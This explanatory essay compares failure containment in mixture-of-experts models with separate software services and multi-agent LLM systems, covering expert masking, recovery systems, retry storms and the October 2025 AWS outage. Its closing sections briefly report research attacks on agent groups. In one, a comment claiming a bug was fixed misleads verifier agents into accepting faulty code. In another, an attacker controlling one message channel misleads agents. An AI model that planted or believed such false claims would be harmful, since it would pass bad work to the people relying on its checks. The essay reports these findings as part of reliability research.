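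Losing many experts lowers scores most on GSM8K, the only test that requires a written solution. With half of the experts masked according to use, the score falls by 53 points, twice as much as on any other test. However, even the intact DeepSeek V3 scored surprisingly low on GSM8K. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with less than a twentieth of the parameters, scored 89.6% when Su and colleagues tested it, so the test settings may have lowered DeepSeek V3's score. The results also depend heavily on the choice of tests. On a harder set, DeepSeek-R1 lost about three quarters of its average score when a random half of its experts was removed.

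The first table shows only on-target damage, because each task lost the experts that it used most. In the second, all ten tests ran without the same experts, so each column is comparable to one row of a damage matrix. With half of the experts gone, scores fall by 11.8 points on GSM8K, 9.9 on ARC-challenge, and between 5 and 6 each on ARC-easy, MMLU and HellaSwag. This damage is broad, as expected when the missing experts have no common function.

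### Whether the result covers super experts

A safe average for losses of 1/32 could still hide a dangerous failure. DeepSeek-R1 lost almost all its reasoning ability without its ten super experts. If a failure removes a fraction *f* of the experts and *K* critical experts are spread at random, the chance of losing at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^K$$

For *K* = 10 super experts, the chance of losing at least one is 15% when a failure removes 1/64 of the experts and 27% when it removes 1/32. If losing one super expert were enough to disable the model, more than a quarter of accelerator failures in a 32-way deployment would disable it.

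These figures are probably too high, because five of the ten experts are shared and ReviveMoE's mask never removes those. Su and colleagues' appendix lists the five routed ones: number 24 in layer 8, number 190 in layer 12, number 64 in layers 13 and 33, and number 202 in layer 14. None of the ten is in the dense layers at the start of the model. If an accelerator holds the same expert numbers in every layer, the two experts numbered 64 fail together, which leaves only four independent chances of losing a routed expert from this list.

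| Assumption | Chance of a hit, 1/64 lost | Chance of a hit, 1/32 lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten critical experts placed at random | 15% | 27% |
| Only the five routed experts, placed at random | 8% | 15% |
| Four expert numbers, each on one accelerator | 6% | 12% |

Li and colleagues may also have unintentionally tested the loss of these experts. All four numbers are even, and the test that removed half of the experts masked every even-numbered one. If V3 has the same super experts as R1 and both papers number experts from 0, that test removed all five routed super experts. It is plausible that V3 and R1 share them, because in other models the same experts remained super experts after post-training. If the smaller tests at regular intervals also started from expert 0, each masked both experts numbered 64, because 64 is a multiple of every interval used.

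DeepSeek V3 still averaged 63.1% with half of its experts gone, which would be hard to explain if losing any one of its five routed super experts were fatal. The remaining shared super experts may be enough to sustain the attention sinks, or rerouting may replace some of the lost experts' work. Su and colleagues skipped all ten super experts at once without rerouting, so the effect of losing one is unknown. The average may also understate the damage, because nine of the ten tests are multiple choice, and R1 collapsed on tasks that required long reasoning.

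Keeping spare copies of super experts would reduce the remaining risk and take little memory. Li and colleagues note that operators usually duplicate experts according to how often the model uses them, so rarely used experts may have no copy. These could include super experts, some of which the router rarely uses in Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues put the size of one DeepSeek-R1 expert at about 2.5 GB, which matches the combined size of all experts with the same number, one from each layer. A single expert in a single layer then takes about 43 MB, so spare copies of all five routed super experts would need only about 0.2 GB.

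### Systems that restore every expert

Tarragon, the system built by Zhang and colleagues, runs attention and experts on separate workers, each with its own accelerator. It keeps inactive copies of experts, called shadow experts, in spare accelerator memory, and a table lists every worker that holds a copy of each expert. If an expert worker stops responding, the attention workers waiting for it send the same token vectors to a shadow expert. An expert stores nothing from earlier tokens, so the copy returns the result the lost expert would have given. A replacement worker starts in the background.

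Attention workers are harder to replace because they hold the attention cache for ongoing conversations. Tarragon continuously copies new cache entries to a separate store, and another worker can load them after a failure. ReviveMoE instead recomputes the cache from the prompt and the text generated so far.

Sun and colleagues call an accelerator and the process that runs on it a rank, and a partial rank failure is the loss of some ranks while the rest keep working. Their system treats missing experts as a state to repair, and looks for each one in up to three places:

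1. the accelerator that will host the expert from now on, which may already have a copy;
2. another working accelerator, which can send its copy directly;
3. a backup in the servers' main memory, which took about 167.5 GB on each of four servers.

The failed rank restarts separately and then rejoins, which requires another short pause. Requests in progress during the failure are lost, and users have to resend them.

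| System and test | Event | Interruption | Full restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReviveMoE, DeepSeek V3 | Copies available or experts missing | about 10 s | 83.1 s |
| ReviveMoE, DeepSeek V3 | Accelerator reassigned | about 53 s | 83.1 s |
| Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 | One rank lost, then restored | 11 s, then 8 s | 348 s |
| Tarragon, Mixtral | Expert worker lost | 0.3 s | about 64 s |
| Tarragon, Mixtral | Attention worker lost | 0.4 s | about 64 s |

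In Sun and colleagues' more detailed results, the second pause after a single failure lasted 4 seconds rather than 8. With up to 16 ranks lost, no pause exceeded 21 seconds.

Tarragon's interruptions are by far the shortest, but they are not directly comparable with the others because Zhang and colleagues tested it on Mixtral, a much smaller model, with 16 GPUs. The restart times also cover different steps, so the ratios between restart and recovery times are not comparable either. Tarragon's speed depends on having a standby copy of the expert ready. Starting a new worker took 18.5 seconds in the system Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, so an expert without a standby would be unavailable for at least that long.

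### Containment by the software and by the model

When an accelerator fails, how long the service stops depends little on how the model's experts divide up their work. If the system cannot run without all its accelerators, losing one that holds only experts for French would also stop arithmetic and code. With standby copies, software could contain the failure even if every expert served every subject, and the service could resume after a fraction of a second and answer as before.

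The interruption times measure how well the software contains a failure. Tarragon and the system from Sun and colleagues both aim to restore the complete model, so their results cannot show how the model behaves without some of its experts. ReviveMoE's accuracy results can show this, although they include the benefit of rerouting. Li and colleagues did not test how DeepSeek V3 performs if the missing experts contribute nothing.

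The choice between the two kinds of protection matters more when failures are larger. Each server in Sun and colleagues' test cluster holds eight GPUs, so a 32-GPU deployment that loses a server could lose a quarter of its experts. In Li and colleagues' tests, a loss of that size lowered the GSM8K score from 64.1% to 53.4% or 31.8%, depending on which experts were missing. ReviveMoE does not yet handle the failure of a whole server, but Sun and colleagues' system can restore the missing experts from its backups.

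ReviveMoE assumes that a failed accelerator may never return, so small losses can add up. Two failures in a 32-way deployment without spare copies would remove 1/16 of the experts. Li and colleagues suggest combining their methods so that the service could continue with some experts missing while another accelerator loads the lost weights in the background. Users would then briefly get answers from a slightly weakened model instead of waiting for a complete one.

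## How a failed service compares with a failed expert

Engineers who build software from separate services expect a failure to stay inside one service. Each service runs in its own process, so a crash cannot directly damage another service's memory. Other programs reach it only through a defined interface, and if it stops working, they receive an error or no reply. Operators can then restart it and leave everything else running. In practice, failures often still spread through the databases and networks that services share. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model lacks most of the protections that a separate service has.

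### One request to a failed service

Suppose a company's assistant program calls separate services for translation, search and arithmetic. The program has 100 workers, each of which handles one request at a time, and 20 requests per second need a translation. Then the translation service hangs, accepting calls but never answering them.

Without any protection, each translation request occupies a worker indefinitely. After five seconds all 100 workers are waiting, and the program can no longer do arithmetic, although the arithmetic service works perfectly. Three common safeguards limit the damage:

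1. A timeout makes the caller give up after a fixed time. With a limit of 2 seconds, about 40 workers are waiting at any moment (20 per second × 2 seconds), which leaves 60 for other requests.
2. A bulkhead gives each service its own pool of workers. If translation may use only 10, the other 90 stay free, and a translation request that finds all 10 busy fails at once.
3. A circuit breaker counts failed calls and stops making them when there are too many. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulate one that opens when half of the calls fail and stays open for 30 seconds. During that time translation requests fail immediately and no worker has to wait.

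When a translation service fails, users who wanted a translation get an error or a fallback, such as the untranslated text, while users who wanted arithmetic notice nothing. A damage matrix for this failure would show one large loss and zeros everywhere else.

Designers have similar expectations of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists behaviours that developers should test for, though a real system may not meet them. If an agent times out, the coordinating program should retry and then escalate the problem. If an agent crashes, the coordinator should give its task to another agent.

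K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a collection of specialised services rather than a single general agent. AI built this way could use the safeguards above, but dividing AI by task does not automatically give each part its own process, database or network.

### How retries prolong a failure

A caller that gets no answer often tries again, which helps if the problem was brief. If the service is overloaded, each retry adds to the load. When a call fails with probability *p* and the caller retries up to *n* times, the expected number of calls per request is

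$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^n = \frac{1 - p^{n+1}}{1 - p}$$

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 3, this is 1.875. In a chain of three services that all follow the same rule, the load on the last one can reach 1.875³, or about 6.6 times normal.

Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services. The load rose by a factor of at most 1.34, much less than the formula predicts, mainly because full queues reject further requests. Retries still lowered the overall success rate from 55.4% to 41.5% in a scenario where 60% of requests failed at three of the five services. In a milder scenario, adding a circuit breaker raised the success rate from 55.1% to 63.7%, slightly below the 65.4% without retries.

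These figures come from a simulation, but risky settings also appear in real code. Mehan and Saluja found 113 retry configurations in 23 open-source Python projects. About 31% retried with no delay, and only one randomized the delay, which stops many callers from retrying at the same moment.

Retries can keep a system down after the original problem has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls a failure metastable if it is temporary but its effect persists after its cause has disappeared. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server that can handle 300 requests per second and normally receives 280. A brief disturbance slows it down until every request exceeds the timeout. Each client then sends its request a second time, which raises the load to 560, so the server cannot catch up even though demand is still 280.

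Retries are one of several causes of metastable failures. According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), the initial shock can increase the load or reduce capacity, and so can the effect that sustains the failure, which gives four classes. Earlier research cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and attributed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to this mechanism.

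Mixture-of-experts layers are less exposed to this problem. If a router masks a lost expert, its tokens go to other experts, whose accelerators then have more work. But each token still uses only *k* experts, so the total load does not multiply.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how one fault spread through a system designed for isolation. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates a name into network addresses. One AWS program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three redundant copies of a second program put the plans into effect. Shortly before midnight on 19 October, two of these copies interfered with each other:

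1. The first copy fell far behind while applying a plan. It had checked that the plan was newer than the previous one, but only at the start.
2. The second copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete outdated ones.
3. The first copy overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan as outdated, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region.

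The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to do it by hand. AWS ran three copies of the automation in case one failed, but having more than one also made the conflict possible.

The table shows how the failure reached other services. Times are Pacific, on 20 October unless stated.

| Service | How the failure reached it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB (database) | Its address record was empty | 2:40 a.m. |
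| EC2 (launches of new virtual servers) | The program that manages physical servers needed DynamoDB | 1:50 p.m. |
| Network Load Balancer | New virtual servers came into use before their network settings arrived | 2:09 p.m. |
| Lambda (runs customers' code) | It needed DynamoDB, and later load balancers and new virtual servers | 2:15 p.m. |
| Redshift (data analysis) | Some clusters needed new virtual servers as replacements | 4:05 a.m. on 21 October |

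Engineers restored the DNS records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the main event lasted more than 14 hours, so most of the disruption came after they had repaired the original fault.

The delay at EC2 fits the definition of a metastable failure. EC2's management program has to renew a lease, a kind of regular check-in, with every physical server. While DynamoDB was unreachable, many leases expired. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it, but they eventually cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the management program.

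A safeguard also made matters worse. Health checks on the load balancers failed because of the late network settings, even where the equipment was healthy. The system automatically took that equipment out of service until engineers turned off the automatic removal.

Isolation worked in some places. Virtual servers that were already running continued normally, and customers with copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies. But the regions were not fully isolated from each other. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers worldwide could not run queries with one type of login, because Redshift checked those logins through a service in Northern Virginia.

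AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* reports that an earlier DynamoDB failure, in September 2015, also affected services that depended on it.

DynamoDB's role here resembles that of attention or a shared expert in a language model, because many parts with different functions rely on it. But engineers can list the dependencies between services and remove some of them. In a standard transformer, every later block reads the residual stream, so engineers have no comparable list of dependencies to reduce.

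### When the service is an AI tool

The outage involved conventional software. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, studied the tools that AI agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. They used a language model to classify problem reports from 1,774 public projects. Of 14,829 failures, 10,393 (70%) were explicit errors, which the caller can see. The true share may be lower, since people are more likely to notice and report an error message than a wrong answer.

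They then injected failures in roughly these proportions while agents worked on 25 tasks. The average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, although the agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and agent software. Seeing an error evidently did not help the agents much when the tool they needed stayed broken, as it did in 91% of the failure mix. Each task used tools from a single server, so the test mostly measures on-target damage and does not show whether a broken tool harms unrelated work.

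How far scores fell depended on whether the model could do without the tool. They fell by 97% on video game trend tasks, which need live data, but by only 19% on unit conversion. In one of the conversion runs, the model calculated every answer from memory.

### One faulty agent in a group

Some systems divide a task among several agents that exchange messages. These systems are closer to a mixture-of-experts model, because each agent's output becomes another agent's input. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six such systems, either by rewriting the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, left the agents unchanged and damaged or blocked the messages between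 them, in 15,882 runs on 100 tasks.

Both studies compared three arrangements: a chain, a flat group and a hierarchy.

| Arrangement | Points lost with one faulty agent | Tasks completed with faulty messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7 | 3.3% |
| Flat | 10.5 | 53.0% |
| Hierarchy | 5.5 | 3.2% |

The first column of results is from Huang and colleagues and the second from Zhou and colleagues. The hierarchy does best in one study and worst in the other, probably because the studies use the word for different designs. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the top agent compares answers from several agents that worked on the same problem, while in Zhou and colleagues' version, a supervisor depends on evidence from a single worker. Zhou and colleagues' flat design is really a chain with an added path that carries an undamaged copy of the worker's evidence directly to the final agent.

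A second source for the same information seems to be what matters. When Zhou and colleagues blocked the message that carried the evidence, the flat design's task completion rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the others. The difference was less than one point when they blocked a message sent before the evidence existed. Switching to the flat design rescued between 19% and 27% of failed runs, while switching to another language model rescued less than 5%.

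Both results call for some caution. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and tested only two systems of each type. Zhou and colleagues counted some runs as failures because required evidence was missing, even if the final answer was right, so the agents gave wrong answers less often than the success rates of about 3% imply.

Dividing knowledge among specialists can also make a group more fragile. *MESA* (2026) measured how often an attacker who controlled one message channel could mislead a group of agents. In a customer-service task, where each agent held different facts, the attack succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents were connected in a chain and 10% when they were densely connected. In a debate, where all the agents had the same question, the average success rate was at most 7%. The DeepSeekMoE tests also suggested that a model is more fragile when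 its experts overlap less.

Damage also varied by task. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one faulty agent lowered scores by 22.6 points in programming but only 4.7 in translation, where a small mistake does less harm to the overall result.

### Mixture of Thoughts

*Mixture of Thoughts* (Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that falls between separate services and experts. It combines seven complete language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, a router picks three models and makes the highest-scoring one the primary model, which writes the answer. Each model can run alone, as a service would, but the models exchange internal vectors, much as experts do. At eight points in the computation, the primary model uses attention to read vectors from the others and adds the result to its own.

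To simulate a server failure, Fein-Ashley and colleagues removed one model at a time without retraining the rest. They report an average loss of 0.57 points, but their results average 1.01. The seven losses range from 0.57 to 1.45. The table shows five of the removals as changes in percentage points.

| Model removed | General knowledge | Mathematics | Chinese | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
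| Mistral (general) | −0.74 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.55 | −0.68 |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | −0.99 | −0.75 | −0.70 | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| Chinese-Mistral (Chinese) | −0.89 | −0.80 | −0.60 | −1.15 | −0.98 |
| Zephyr (chat) | −1.19 | −1.05 | −0.85 | −1.40 | −1.38 |
| Dolphin 2.9 (general) | −1.44 | −1.30 | −1.15 | −1.65 | −1.73 |

The system tolerates the loss of any one model, but the damage spreads beyond that model's specialty. Removing the Chinese specialist lowers scores in Chinese less than in any other subject. Removing the mathematics specialist lowers the mathematics score by fewer points than removing Zephyr does, even though Zephyr answers only 33% of the mathematics problems correctly on its own.

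Redundancy is the likely explanation. On its own, Dolphin 2.9 scores 69.8% in mathematics, about the same as MetaMath's 69.6%, and a Llama model in the group is better at Chinese than the Chinese specialist. The differences between the cells are also small, and the code test has only about 49 problems, so one problem is worth about two points.

Fein-Ashley and colleagues tested what happens when a model is removed entirely, but not when it returns wrong vectors. Those vectors could enter the primary model's computation directly, as a corrupted expert's output does.

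### The four questions of containment

The table applies the four questions from the start to both designs.

| Question | Expert in a mixture-of-experts model | Separate service |
|---|---|---|
| Does the loss stay with one function? | Sometimes, in part. Removing groups of domain-only experts from DeepSeek-R1 mostly harmed their own domain, but losing super experts harms almost everything. | Only if nothing else depends on the service. In the AWS outage, running virtual servers continued, but many other services failed. |
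| Do other parts receive bad input? | Almost always, through the residual stream, though the effect is often small. | Not directly after a clean crash, because the caller gets an error or nothing. A wrong reply can pass from one agent to the next, as Zhou and colleagues found. |
| Does anything detect the failure? | Usually if an accelerator crashes, but not if an expert outputs zeros or wrong numbers. | Usually if a message is lost or late. Often not if its content is incomplete or wrong. |
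| Can operators restore the failed part alone? | Yes, by reloading its weights. ReviveMoE did this in about 53 seconds by reassigning an accelerator. Text written during the fault stays wrong. | In principle. At AWS, EC2 took more than 11 hours to recover fully after engineers had repaired the original fault. |

Experts have an advantage over services when a small loss of quality is acceptable. Users would probably not have noticed if DeepSeek V3 had lost one expert in 32. A failed service call returns no result, so the function is unavailable unless somebody has prepared a substitute.

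Services have the advantage when a wrong answer is worse than a delay, as with a payment. When a call to a service fails, the caller knows and can retry, use another provider or tell the user. A model that has lost some of its experts keeps producing fluent text, and neither the user nor the calling program can easily tell that it has become worse at mathematics.

### Wrong answers in the right form

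A service boundary offers little protection if the service returns a wrong answer in a valid format. Zhou and colleagues measured how often a failed task gave no immediate sign of trouble.

| Fault in the message | Failures without an immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning changed | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

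In one case, a message reached the verifying agent without three pieces of evidence that the task required. The agent accepted it because the rest was readable.

The same weakness appeared in the AWS outage. The company's Support Center switched to another region as planned, and it could bypass the subsystem that holds account data if that subsystem failed to respond. But the subsystem returned invalid responses, so the bypass did not start and customers could not open support cases for almost three hours.

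Checking the content of messages can help contain a fault. Huang and colleagues told agents to question what they received and added another agent to inspect and correct every message. In a chain of three programming agents, one faulty agent had lowered the score from 76.2% to 43.3%, and these measures raised it to 75.0%. Such checks are easier with services and agents because they exchange text or structured data. An expert outputs a vector, and a program has no simple way to test whether that vector is correct.

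Checks by language models are vulnerable to false claims. In all six systems, Huang and colleagues could mislead agents into accepting faulty code by adding a comment that the bug had been corrected.
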